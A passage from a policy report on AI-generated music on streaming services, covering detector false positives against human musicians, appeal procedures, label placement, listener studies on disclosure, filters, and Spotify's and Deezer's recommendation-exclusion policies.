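The two questions therefore need separate evidence. Spotify's AI Persona badge, which NPR describes as a label for AI profiles that pose as human artists, is based on the profile's public identity, not its audio. An audio flag may be a good reason to review a profile, since synthetic performers often have AI-generated music, but it shouldn't count as proof that the performer is synthetic. A clean score shouldn't end an inquiry either. If an artist hides her face, a private video call or an identity check by her distributor would show whether she is a real person without publishing her name.

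### Musicians wrongly flagged

In April 2026 TuneCore questioned whether the American metalcore band Zao had used generative AI on a new EP, *Pillars*. Zao had been releasing music through TuneCore for more than ten years. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the band published its recording sessions to prove its case and at first could not reach a person at the company who could explain the decision. That same month, TuneCore's parent company, Believe, announced a stricter policy that uses detection to block music from unlicensed generators, even when AI made only part of a track.

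The same distributor flagged a song by Papa Michigan, a veteran of Jamaican dancehall. He responded on social media by showing the studio and the musicians who had played on the track, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026). In a third case, another distributor, Ditto Music, flagged "I Need U" by the independent artist JKLN and pulled it from Apple Music and several other services. She had written, produced, recorded and mixed the song herself, according to Wieduwilt's *Real artist’s song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music*.

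These accounts come mainly from the musicians, and none includes the detector's score. But someone with a generated track would struggle to produce evidence like Zao's sessions or Michigan's players. All three accounts also involve distributors, whose flags can stop a song before anyone hears it, while a service's flag usually adds a label to a song that is already out.

Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, concludes that the tools do more harm than good. The arithmetic doesn't support this conclusion for a service where nearly half of uploads are AI and the detector is as accurate as Deezer says. The conclusion is easier to defend for distributors that receive little AI music and use weaker detectors. In both cases, false positives harm a few people who did nothing wrong, and those people need a remedy even if the system works well on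 average.

Listeners also mistake human music for AI music. According to 凤凰网, Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years' experience, remade a song he first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for comments. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some listeners doubted that he had written the song. Spotify plans to accept reports from listeners, but these deserve no more trust than a detector's score, and the same appeal process should cover both.

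### A correction procedure

Musicians have no industry-wide way to appeal a wrong AI label. iMusician advises them to contact their distributor first, and Deezer also accepts complaints through an artist support form. But the distributor may be unable to help, because streaming services run their own detection and the result overrides the distributor's tag, as iMusician explained in a reply in *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*.

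A disclosure rule could require the following procedure from any company, distributor or service, that flags a track against its uploader's declaration.

**Notice.** The company tells the musician directly, and copies in the distributor, before the label appears. The message names the track, the detector and its version, the score, and the generator the track supposedly resembles, so that the musician has something specific to answer. It also states what will happen next and how to appeal. Such a message is easier to write when the detector's results can be explained, and Dugelay and colleagues give recourse after false positives as one reason to build detectors of this kind.

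In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music asks for two kinds of evidence. Evidence about the track includes project files from the editing software, separate recordings of each part, rough demos, and film of the composing or recording. Evidence about the artist includes a long social media history, live footage, and press coverage.

When a recording is disputed, a rule should accept evidence about the track alone. Press coverage doesn't show who played on a song, and a teenager who records in her bedroom may have none. Someone could load AI-generated parts into project files, so the reviewer should look for signs of work over time, such as rejected takes and dated drafts. Musicians without files could perform the song on a video call or offer statements from the people who played on it. The company should keep all of this evidence private.

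A human reviewer who can change the result examines the evidence. Running the track through a second detector may help, but two detectors trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewer should treat the detector's score as a reason for the inquiry, not as part of the proof. Oh warns that detector errors can harm creators when people treat scores as proof of authorship or fraud.

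Reviews cost money, though probably less than a large service might claim. In the example with 100,000 uploads a day, if all 56 wrongly flagged musicians and 1% of the people who uploaded the 43,120 AI tracks appealed, the service would receive about 487 appeals a day. At half an hour each, these would occupy about 30 full-time reviewers. If far more AI uploaders appealed, the service could start by rejecting appeals that included no evidence.

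Ditto Music promises to review evidence within seven days, which is a reasonable limit for other companies too. A company that misses this deadline should remove the label until it reaches a decision. If a musician delivers a song at least two weeks before its release date, the company should decide before that date, because a delay can ruin a publicity campaign.

To correct a wrong label, the company removes it, notifies every other company that received the wrong information, and keeps a record so that a later scan doesn't flag the same recording again. It then compensates the musician for their losses.

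Suppose a song was getting 2,000 streams a week when the service wrongly labeled it and stopped recommending it. Over the next three weeks it got 800 a week, and the service withheld the royalties. At the earlier rate of $10 per 1,000 streams, the service owes $24 for the 2,400 streams the song got and $36 for the 3,600 it probably lost. For a new song with no streaming history, the service could estimate the loss from the artist's previous releases.

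The money should come from the company that made the mistake, because taking it from the royalty pool would make other musicians pay for the error. Since $60 is hardly worth an evening of gathering files, the rule should also set a minimum payment and offer the song the playlist consideration it missed.

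## Show the label to listeners

Many listeners never open an artist's page, so they may miss even a correct label if it appears only there. Drafters have to choose where a label appears, what it looks like and whether listeners can act on it.

### Where the label appears

On October 14, 2026, YouTube Music began labeling songs made "primarily" with generative AI. The label appears on the player screen. Tapping it opens a menu with more information, such as "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI" (McNeal, *Hate AI songs?*, 2026). *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music* (ROMBO Magazine, 2026) reports that YouTube has set no date for adding labels to the main YouTube app, where most of the listening happens.

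A listener sees this label only after the song has started, and only if she looks at her phone, so it doesn't help her choose a song from a playlist.

Spotify shows its two kinds of disclosure in different places. The AI Persona badge appears on profiles, in search results and on playlist rows. The AI Credits, which describe the recording, appear in the Song Credits of the mobile app, giacomo.mov reports in *Spotify's AI Labels Are Here. Now What?* A listener can therefore spot invented singers at a glance but has to open each song's credits to check for AI vocals.

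YouTube puts the label for realistic AI content below the player, or over the picture in Shorts, its short vertical videos. The disclosure for animated or slightly altered videos appears only in the expanded description, where few people will look. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* points out that this gives musicians a reason to prefer stylized AI visuals, much as Spotify's photorealism test does.

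| Place | When the listener sees it | Example | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track row or search result | Before playing | Spotify's AI Persona badge | People who shuffle a playlist without reading it |
| Player page | After the song starts | YouTube Music | People whose phone is in a pocket |
| Artist page | On opening the profile | Spotify's AI Persona badge | Most playlist listeners |
| Song credits | After opening a menu | Spotify's AI Credits | Nearly everyone |
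| Spoken notice | Before or after the song | No major music service appears to offer one | Nobody, but it interrupts the music |

The track row is the best single place for the label because listeners see it while they are still choosing. Fully AI-generated music draws at most 3% of streams on Deezer, so labeling it would add few marks to an ordinary playlist. Services would have a stronger objection about clutter on small screens if they also had to label AI-assisted music, which could become very common.

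### Icons, words and speech

The record industry's proposed icons, a capital "AI" for generated tracks and a lowercase "ai" for assisted ones, fit easily on a track row. But a listener who sees "ai" alone won't understand the lowercase unless she knows that there are two icons. The services could solve this by spelling out "AI-Assisted" on the player page and when she taps the icon.

Small changes in wording can change what people conclude. ROMBO Magazine gives Apple's planned label as "Made by AI", but Apple's email to its partners said "Made With AI". "With" suggests that a musician used AI as a tool, while "by" suggests that no musician was involved. YouTube's phrase, "altered or fully generated", could describe anything from a retouched voice to a song made from one prompt, but the label is meant only for songs that AI mainly created. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng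 and colleagues (2026) tested clear and ambiguous labels on 760 people using imitations of the video services Bilibili and TikTok, and found that the ambiguous labels acted as barriers to the content.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The EU's legal term, "deep fake", would therefore be a poor label for a singer whose producer openly says she is invented.

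An icon can carry more detail than two letters. Stuff (2025) draws a comparison with Canada's MAPL system, which is used to decide whether a song counts as Canadian based on its music, artist, production and lyrics. The MAPL symbol on Canadian records is a small circle divided into quarters, one for each of these elements. A similar symbol could show separately whether AI supplied the voice, the instruments or the words.

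On-screen labels don't help someone listening through a smart speaker. "AI" and "ai" sound the same when read aloud, so voice assistants and the screen readers that blind people use need the full phrase. A spoken notice before every song would soon become tiresome. A better rule would have the assistant give the label whenever someone asks what is playing, and let listeners choose to hear it with every song. China's standard rhythm for AI audio is brief and might be less annoying than a spoken sentence.

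### What happens when listeners know

The most useful music experiments are in *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), which reports three studies with German-speaking participants. For the first, the researchers asked 2,000 people about AI music in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found no clear rejection of it. In 2024 they had 425 people rate electronic dance music and told only some of them that AI had generated it. Being told made no difference to the ratings, whether or not the music had vocals.

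The third study had 1,248 participants, all regular listeners of pop or electronic dance music. The researchers varied whether the songs were made by humans or AI, and whether listeners were told which. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay about the same for both kinds. Telling listeners made them less eager to hear the AI songs again and lowered the amount they would pay for them. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to pop listeners.

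One possible reason is that dance music fans already expect machines to make the sounds, while pop sells a singer's personality. If so, labeling the singer as synthetic might have a larger effect than labeling the recording. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Wu and Holmes studied whether people imagine a story while they listen to music in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026). They played eight one-minute instrumental pieces to 300 American adults. Four were by composers such as Beethoven and Ravel, and four were imitations that the researchers made with the AI program AIVA. During each piece, the screen showed the label "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", which was false half the time.

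Participants imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI. On a six-point scale, they rated how engaging the stories were at an average of 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference.

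That effect is small, and the design may have made it larger than it would be on a streaming service. Everyone saw both labels in turn, and the experiment had no unlabeled pieces. The words "Composer: Human" may have encouraged stories as much as "Composer: AI" discouraged them. On a streaming service, a human recording would normally carry no label.

A smaller experiment in Singapore found the opposite. Suqi Chia and two colleagues played 64 university students 30-second excerpts from eight pop songs, all made with Suno, but told them that a human had composed four. Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, reports that the students felt more happiness, interest, awe and energy during the songs labeled AI. The labels did not affect how likely they were to buy a song. The sample was young and small, and the researchers had dropped some of the original 90 participants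 for guessing the purpose of the study or not paying attention. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every audience dislikes the label.

### Informed, put off or unaware

These experiments measure whether a label lowers ratings, but a lower rating isn't necessarily bad. One listener may learn a fact she cares about and choose accordingly, which is the purpose of the rule. Another may think less of the music because she reads too much into the label, which is stigma, and a third may never notice the label.

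There is good evidence that listeners need a label to act on their views about AI music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, participants who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI piece 66.7% of the time, apparently because many mistook it for the human one. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes the same pattern for pictures. People tend to credit the works they like to humans, whoever made them, so a label matters most on the songs they enjoy.

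People can also believe a label without responding any differently. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Of those who were told that an expert AI or a human had written it, 92% believed the label, but it did not change how much the argument persuaded them or whether they would share it. Such a label still succeeds, because it gives people a fact they can use when it matters to them.

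A label creates stigma when listeners assume more AI was used than actually was. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of headlines labeled AI to an assumption that a machine had done everything. A band that used AI only for the strings on one song could face the same assumption. Suspicion also depends on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and called some of them AI-written. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. Streaming services now offer a similar mixture of human and AI music.

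Laboratory studies usually put the label in the middle of the screen, but people often miss it in everyday use. EMARKETER's *Consumers are struggling to recognize AI in music* cites a 2024 survey by Yahoo and Publicis in which only one person in four noticed the disclosure on AI-made advertisements, although 96% said such disclosures would make them trust a brand more. Listeners will presumably be even less likely to notice a label they must open a menu to find.

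Streaming data could show how much labels affect ordinary listening, but no service appears to have published a song's stream counts from before and after it was labeled. Deezer has labeled AI music since 2025, but the label's effect there is hard to isolate because Deezer also keeps those tracks out of its recommendations, and Michigan Public reports that most of the tracks' streams on Deezer are fraudulent.

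The post by giacomo.mov cites data from more than 2,400 marketing campaigns in which songs that disclosed AI use performed about as well as songs that did not. This is weak evidence because the site sells AI music videos and the post doesn't say whose campaigns they were. The musicians who chose to disclose may also have differed from the rest.

People do not always act on the preferences they state. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that readers rated a short story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much for it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The result conflicts with that of Friedrichsen and colleagues, who found a fall in willingness to pay for music. Until services run trials on real listeners, drafters should expect labels to have a modest effect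 and acknowledge that it could be close to zero.

### Musicians who used a little AI

Many musicians fear the AI label. In a survey of music creators by Cyanite, a company that sells music-analysis software, nearly 73% said they would be very concerned if somebody labeled their human-made music as AI. About 83% of respondents said they want to know when others use AI in a track. Musicians evidently value this information but believe audiences will penalize music labeled as AI.

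Their case is strongest for modest uses. A songwriter who records her own voice and guitar and generates a string part has done most of what her fans admire. If an "ai" label beside her song leads some of them to assume that software wrote it, their mistake hurts her. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook warns in the giacomo.mov post that voluntary disclosure can backfire if it leads audiences to punish honest people and spare dishonest ones.

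Supporters of showing the label reply that nobody is entitled to an audience that would leave if it knew the truth. Listeners may prefer human violinists for any reason or none, and if the songwriter loses some streams because they have accurate information, they have made a legitimate choice. Friedrichsen and colleagues add that disclosure could help human musicians, since people in their study would pay less for AI songs only once they knew the songs were AI-generated.

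The reply is right about accurate information, but it doesn't justify a true label that most people misread. None of the music experiments described here tested a label for partial AI use, so they don't show how many listeners would take "AI-Assisted" to mean "made by a machine". Labels by role, such as "AI strings", would avoid much of the problem because they leave little room for a false guess.

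It can also help to say why AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Li and Lu on news pictures, in which people responded better to a generated image when the publisher said it was protecting somebody's privacy than when it said it was saving money. A line in the credits explaining that AI restored Randy Travis's voice after his stroke would give fans a reason that an icon can't. Services would have to keep such notes short and factual so that they don't turn into advertising.

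### What people conclude about unlabeled songs

Labels also change how people see unlabeled items. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, six real photographs and six AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. For the other two, the researchers labeled three randomly chosen AI images "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

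The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in an image by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by almost the same amount. People who had been in a labeled group also believed the unlabeled images slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points. Most of that increase seems to have been in belief in real photographs, where it was justified, but the experiment was too small to be sure. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports, from two larger experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

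These studies used pictures, mostly of political news, and asked about events. Nobody seems to have repeated them with songs. The same effect is plausible in music, and perhaps stronger, because listeners have fewer other clues to rely on.

Explaining to listeners that a missing label proves nothing may not help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* cites research in which warnings on disputed content increased trust in unmarked items, even after researchers explained the labeling policy to participants. Marking the genuine items may work better. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pennycook and others in which a "Verified" label on checked news headlines removed this extra trust.

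The nearest equivalent in music is the "Verified by Spotify" badge, but it would make small acts look suspicious because they can't qualify for one.

### The sticker on explicit records

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares the proposed AI icons with the parental advisory sticker, which the American record industry also designed for itself. In 1985 the Parents Music Resource Center, co-founded by Tipper Gore, a senator's wife, demanded warnings on records with sexual or violent lyrics, and a Senate committee held a hearing. That November the RIAA agreed that its members would print either a warning on such albums or the lyrics on the sleeve.

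Each record company chose its own wording, size and position for parental warning labels, so parents didn't know what to look for. The industry took about five years to agree on one design, and did so under threat of legislation. The RIAA introduced the standard black-and-white logo in 1990, while several state legislatures were considering compulsory labels. AI labels aren't standardized yet, and Apple, Spotify, Deezer and YouTube each use their own.

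The logo became uniform, but record companies and artists apply their own standards for what counts as explicit, and the RIAA doesn't check their decisions in advance.

It is hard to show that the parental advisory sticker changed what children heard. In an experiment published in 1992, Peter Christenson found no sign that the sticker made adolescents like an album more, which some critics had feared. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2000 that when it sent shoppers aged 13 to 16 to buy stickered recordings, shops sold to them 85% of the time.

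The sticker had a clearer effect on sellers. Walmart refused to stock albums that carried it, so record companies made edited versions to get onto the shelves. With AI labels, too, the decisions of a few large services may matter more than how individual listeners respond.

On streaming services, the old warning sticker became a small "E" beside the song. Software can read this label, so services such as Spotify let users or parents block every song that has it, and parents no longer have to inspect each record.

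### Filters

A filter does the same for AI music. It works even if the listener never looks at the screen or notices a label. As of early December 2026, few services offered a filter.

| Service | What the listener can control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal | Keeping AI-tagged tracks out of her streams, library and recommendations; reporting untagged ones | Available before Tidal's November ban on wholly AI-generated tracks |
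| Deezer | Excluding AI-generated music, including from searches | Promised for the end of 2026 |
| YouTube Music | Filtering out AI music | In development, with no date |
| Spotify | Following an AI Persona to receive recommendations of its music | Announced in August 2026 |

For now, the YouTube Music label "won't clean up your feed", according to *YouTube Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming* (Bonggolto, 2026). ROMBO Magazine attributes the news about YouTube to TechCrunch. Spotify's control is opt-in and covers invented performers but not real people who release AI-generated songs. BGR's *YouTube Music Needs This One Key Tidal Feature* describes Tidal's controls.

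A filter can only remove music that the service has labeled. Listeners who switch it on will still hear AI music that the detector missed, and may be more likely to take it for human-made because they believe the filter caught everything. The switch should therefore read "hide music labeled as AI".

Filters also make labeling mistakes more serious. A wrong label alone may put off a few listeners, but a filter hides the song from everyone who has it turned on, and none of them can notice the error. A service should show how many songs it has hidden in a playlist and let the listener look at them. It should also stop filtering a track while the musician's appeal is open.

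Filters also give uploaders more reason to lie. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 41% of listeners said they would filter out fully AI-generated music. If they did, declaring AI use on a track that would otherwise earn $1,000 would cost the uploader $410. With a $200 penalty for hiding AI use, the uploader would still gain by hiding it unless the service caught more than 410 ÷ 610, or 67%, of such tracks. If only 5% of listeners used the filter, that threshold would fall to 20%. Few people change the settings in any app, so 5% may be closer to actual use.

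Listeners should be able to hide fully AI-generated recordings, AI lead vocals and synthetic performers separately. A single switch would repeat the mistake of a single "AI artist" mark. With separate switches, Xania Monet's fans could keep her songs, and someone who objects only to invented performers could still hear a real producer's Suno tracks.

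## Decide whether labeled music is recommended

A filter affects only the listeners who switch it on, but a streaming service can also keep labeled music out of everybody's playlists and automatic suggestions while leaving it in the catalog for anyone who searches. This practice, called recommendation exclusion, hurts an unknown act far more than a famous one. Fans of a star can search for her by name, but nobody searches for Iris Quell, the invented folk singer, before hearing of her.

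### How much listening the services steer

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2022 study of music streaming found that about 20% of streams came from playlists supplied by the service and another 11% from autoplay and stations. The service therefore chose the song for a little under a third of streams.

That average covers both famous and unknown acts, and new acts probably depend on the service much more. *Spotify Pay-to-Promote Backlash*, by the investment research site Sacra, cites Spotify's figure that 33% of discoveries on the platform happen in personalized recommendations. Spotify decides what counts as a discovery, and it publishes no overall share of streams from algorithmic playlists, according to Dynamoi's *Spotify Algorithm Statistics*. But Spotify tells musicians that a place on a hand-picked playlist "can mark a turning point".

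Suppose two acts each get 10,000 streams a month. A well-known band with the average mix of stream sources loses at most 3,100 if it is excluded from recommendations. Iris gets 9,000 of hers from Discover Weekly and autoplay, so exclusion leaves her with 1,000. She also reaches fewer people who might follow her or add her songs to their own playlists.

Pro-rata royalties depend on each track's share of plays, so whoever fills the playlists also influences how the royalty pool is divided. Antal and Ormosi (2022), in *Competition concerns in the music streaming market*, warned British regulators that pro-rata royalties and service-made playlists together put competition at risk.

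### Three settings

**A label that doesn't affect ranking.** In 2025, Spotify promised not to down-rank tracks for disclosing AI use and said that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". The same announcement introduced a filter to keep spam out of recommendations, including mass uploads, duplicates, artificially short tracks and similar tricks. AI tracks could still be filtered out as spam.

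**Exclusion unless the listener opts in.** Since September 2026, Spotify has excluded profiles with the AI Persona badge from editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. Spotify says listeners can allow these recommendations, for example by following AI Personas. It is unclear whether following one persona also allows recommendations of others.

The policy doesn't cover playlists made by users. If The Velvet Sundown appeared today and got a badge, someone could still hear it by shuffling a stranger's "Vietnam War Music" playlist. But the recommender would no longer use those plays to recommend the band to other people, which is how the band reached much of its audience in 2025.

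**Exclusion of all detected AI tracks.** Deezer keeps a track out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists if its detector classifies the track as fully AI-generated, whoever the performer is. Wendel reports that Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. That total probably includes older music already in the catalog, because Deezer tagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026 would bring the number tagged to only about 35 million.

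The table assumes that each service classifies the act correctly and that no spam filter has caught it.

| Act | Label only | Spotify's AI Persona rule | Deezer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Quell: generated songs, lifelike invented singer | Recommended | Excluded unless followed | Excluded |
| Lifelike invented singer, music recorded by people | Recommended | Excluded unless followed | Recommended |
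| Real producer releasing Suno tracks under his own name | Recommended | Recommended | Excluded |
| Cartoon rabbit with Suno songs | Recommended | Recommended | Excluded |
| Human band with AI drums | Recommended | Recommended | Usually recommended |

Spotify and Deezer agree about Iris and the human band but disagree about the three acts in between. A rule worded only as "AI acts shall not be recommended" would let each service decide which of those three acts it covers.

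### What Deezer's exclusion achieved

Deezer says fully AI-generated music gets only 1% to 3% of its streams because excluding it from recommendations limits how many people come across it. That may be partly true, but AI music also draws little listening on Apple Music, which reported a share under 0.5% and, according to Houghton, relies mostly on checks at the distributor instead of exclusion.

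Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams on these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that still holds, genuine listening to AI music on Deezer is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, about the same as Apple's figure. The comparison is rough, since Apple may have counted differently.

Excluding AI tracks from recommendations can also inflate the 85% figure, because it removes plays by ordinary listeners but not by bots, which don't need a recommendation to play a track. If AI tracks had 100 streams, 60 from bots and 40 from people, and 30 of those 40 came through recommendations, removing the 30 would raise the bots' share from 60% to 86% (60 of 70 streams) with no increase in fraud. Deezer's numbers therefore don't measure how much fraud AI music attracts on a service that recommends it.

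Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, wondered whether AI music might be a new genre or something young people liked. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer removed the songs from its playlists partly to see how many people would stream them anyway, and about 70% of the remaining streams proved fraudulent. Few people sought out the music, but that is true of any new act. To learn whether listeners would have liked it, Deezer would have to keep recommending it to a random group of users and compare their skips and saves with everyone else's.

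Excluding a track from recommendations can also lead to its deletion. Since July 2026, Deezer has had a policy of removing AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, and tracks it never recommends are much more likely to go unstreamed for that long.

### Spotify's October figures

On October 20, 2026, Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations and removed more than 75 million from the platform. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) and several other headlines describe these tracks as AI music, but Spotify called them "slop" and "spam". Both categories can include music that people made, such as one recording uploaded under 50 titles, so neither total shows how many AI tracks Spotify acted on.

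The 50 million covers 2026 up to the announcement. The period for the 75 million is unclear, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out, and the number is an old one:

- In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed over 75 million spammy tracks in the previous 12 months.
- In July 2026, Sam Duboff, who runs its artist marketing and policy, gave the total again. TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) presented it as the number removed by then, while Tubefilter (2026) tied it to a 12-month period.
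- In October 2026 it appeared a third time, now for "serious or repeated violations of our rules", according to Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*.

If Spotify's removal figure is a running total, the company has removed very little since September 2025. If it is a fresh annual count, removals barely changed while AI uploads grew quickly. Spotify may also be repeating its 2025 number. Because it is unclear which is true, the figure is not good evidence of a trend.

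Many of the 50 million tracks were probably getting few recommendations anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset said to cover 99% of Spotify's catalog in July 2025, with 256 million entries and about 185 million distinct recordings. The paper also mapped which tracks Spotify's recommendation system links to one another, and the connected core of that network held only 33 million tracks. Comparing recommended plays before and after the change would measure its effect better than counting tracks.

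Spotify picks the tracks by combining listener feedback, upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detectors, because "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own", according to a statement quoted by Stereogum. That is sensible, given how poorly some detectors perform on unfamiliar human music. It also means that a track's AI origin is now a factor in Spotify's ranking, despite the 2025 promise of equal treatment.

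Spotify also said that the tracks its listeners skipped, ignored or rejected were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. Some of this overlap is inevitable because the company uses listener engagement to identify slop.

### What the service gains

A service's choice of setting may depend on what it pays for the music. Suppose it pays out 65% of its revenue as royalties, divided by share of streams. If a tenth of listening moves from human bands to Suno tracks paid at the ordinary rate, the service still pays out 65%. The bands earn less, but the service gains only if it pays a lower rate for the Suno tracks.

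If the service can get some music at a discount, and its contracts let it keep the difference, then:

saving = 65 × share of streams moved × discount

| Where 10% of streams go | Discount | Saved per 100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI uploads at the ordinary rate | 0% | 0 |
| Songs with a 30% discount | 30% | 1.95 |
| Music at half the rate | 50% | 3.25 |

The service kept 35 after royalties, so an extra 3.25 raises what it keeps by about 9%. That is a strong incentive, and cheap human music creates the same one.

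*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a platform that knows what listeners like and carries music from two competing labels. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose background music. The platform favors whichever label costs it less, but only up to a point, because annoyed listeners put more effort into choosing their own songs and are then willing to pay less for the subscription. The model doesn't include AI and wasn't tested on data, but it suggests looking for bias in playlists for studying, sleeping and cooking, where people listen least closely.

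### Perfect Fit Content

The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* in January 2025 that Spotify had a program of this kind, called Perfect Fit Content. In her account, production companies supplied cheap background music under made-up artist names, and Spotify steered it onto its own mood playlists in place of more expensive music. People often call these acts "ghost artists".

Spotify told Billboard in 2017 that it had never created fake artists and put them on playlists, and its September 2025 policy states that it "does not create or own music". Neither statement answers Pelly's main point, because in her account outside companies made the music, and the question is whether Spotify paid less for it and favored it for that reason.

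The AI Persona rule can also miss the ghost artists. A listener who plays a pianist with a made-up name and no real career is misled much as one who plays Iris is. But Spotify's rule leaves the pianist in its recommendations because human musicians recorded the piano and the profile may show no AI-generated face. A rule against deceptive performers should cover both, and the service's financial interest in one of them should be the weakest reason to exempt it.

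### Discovery Mode

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets a label or artist pick songs to promote, and Spotify adds that choice to the signals it uses to select songs for Radio, Autoplay and some personalized mixes. It charges no upfront fee but keeps 30% of the recording royalties from streams in those places.

A song that would have earned $100 there now earns $70 for the same plays, so it needs about 43% more streams to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If every label enrolls its songs, no label gains an advantage and all of them earn 30% less there. In Gambato and Sandrini's model, a label the platform already favors may accept the discount only to stop its rival from taking its place.

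Critics compare Discovery Mode with payola. In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York, arguing that Spotify sold the feature to labels while letting listeners believe that its suggestions reflected their own taste. Spotify called the claims nonsense. It said that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect editorial playlists, and that the company discloses the program in its app and on its website. But listeners can't tell from a general notice which songs in their queue have the discount.

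AI could make it easier to offer discounts. Wu and colleagues estimate that a Suno or Udio subscription produces songs for less than two cents each. At that cost, an uploader can give up 30% of the royalties and still profit, while a band that paid for a studio may not be able to. The AI Persona exclusion would block Iris from using this advantage, but not the real producer who releases Suno tracks under his own name.

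### The services' own AI products

Spotify also has AI music products. In 2026 it agreed with Universal on a tool for making AI remixes of licensed songs, and in October Hypebot reported that artists with Believe and TuneCore could opt in. TuneCore rejects fully AI-generated tracks, so its musicians can license their songs for AI remixing but can't use it to release a song made entirely with Suno. The distinction depends on permission and payment, not on whether AI made the sound.

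Spotify's chief executive defended the Universal deal as an alternative to slop and piracy. This is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, since a remix the singer has agreed to and earns money from doesn't wrong her the way an unauthorized copy does. Tubefilter noted in August that Spotify, unlike some other platforms, had not introduced a tool for generating publicly accessible content, so listeners were not yet finding such remixes in the ordinary catalog.

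The incentive depends on terms that outsiders can't see. *Spotify CEO Defends AI Music Move as Alternative to 'Slop' and Piracy* (2026), a reposted news story of uncertain origin, says Spotify had not disclosed the financial terms or how it would share the revenue. Spotify has no reason to prefer remixes if they pay rights holders as much as ordinary streams, but if they pay less, it has the same reason to prefer them as it does the half-rate music.

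A remix of a real singer also has no invented performer, so the AI Persona rule would never exclude it. That may be the right result, but a company shouldn't be able to reach it by defining the category to exempt its own products. A disclosure rule could require any service that excludes AI music to apply the same test to music it commissions or licenses at a discount, and to mark recommended tracks for which it pays a reduced rate.

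So far, the incentive argument is a poor explanation of how Spotify treats ordinary AI uploads. There is no good evidence that Spotify pays less for them, and it cut their reach in 2026. Deezer has interests too, since it gains goodwill from record companies by protecting their share of the royalty pool.

### Whether recommenders already favor AI music

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a recommender favors AI music over comparable human music. Two pieces of research suggest how this could happen.

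A recommender has no listening data for a new song, so some systems estimate its appeal from its sound. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) tested three such methods on three collections of multimedia items. The methods greatly overrated some new items that resembled popular ones, even when hardly anyone wanted them.

AI generators tend toward popular styles. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) describes tests in which the generator Mureka produced music in six regional genres. In five, the results were closer to pop and rock than real recordings of the genre were. Suno's opera and ghazal (a form of sung poetry) were also closer to real pop than to real recordings of those genres. If new AI songs sound like hits, a recommender that favors songs resembling hits might promote them more than they deserve.

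Wu and colleagues' findings on Spotify suggest the opposite. They identified AI tracks released since January 2024 by looking up the same recordings on Deezer, which labels AI music, and matched 77% of the new releases. About 93% of the AI music had few or no plays and was rarely recommended. Fewer than 3% of the AI artists had released more tracks than all the others combined, and these artists had hits less than a third as often.

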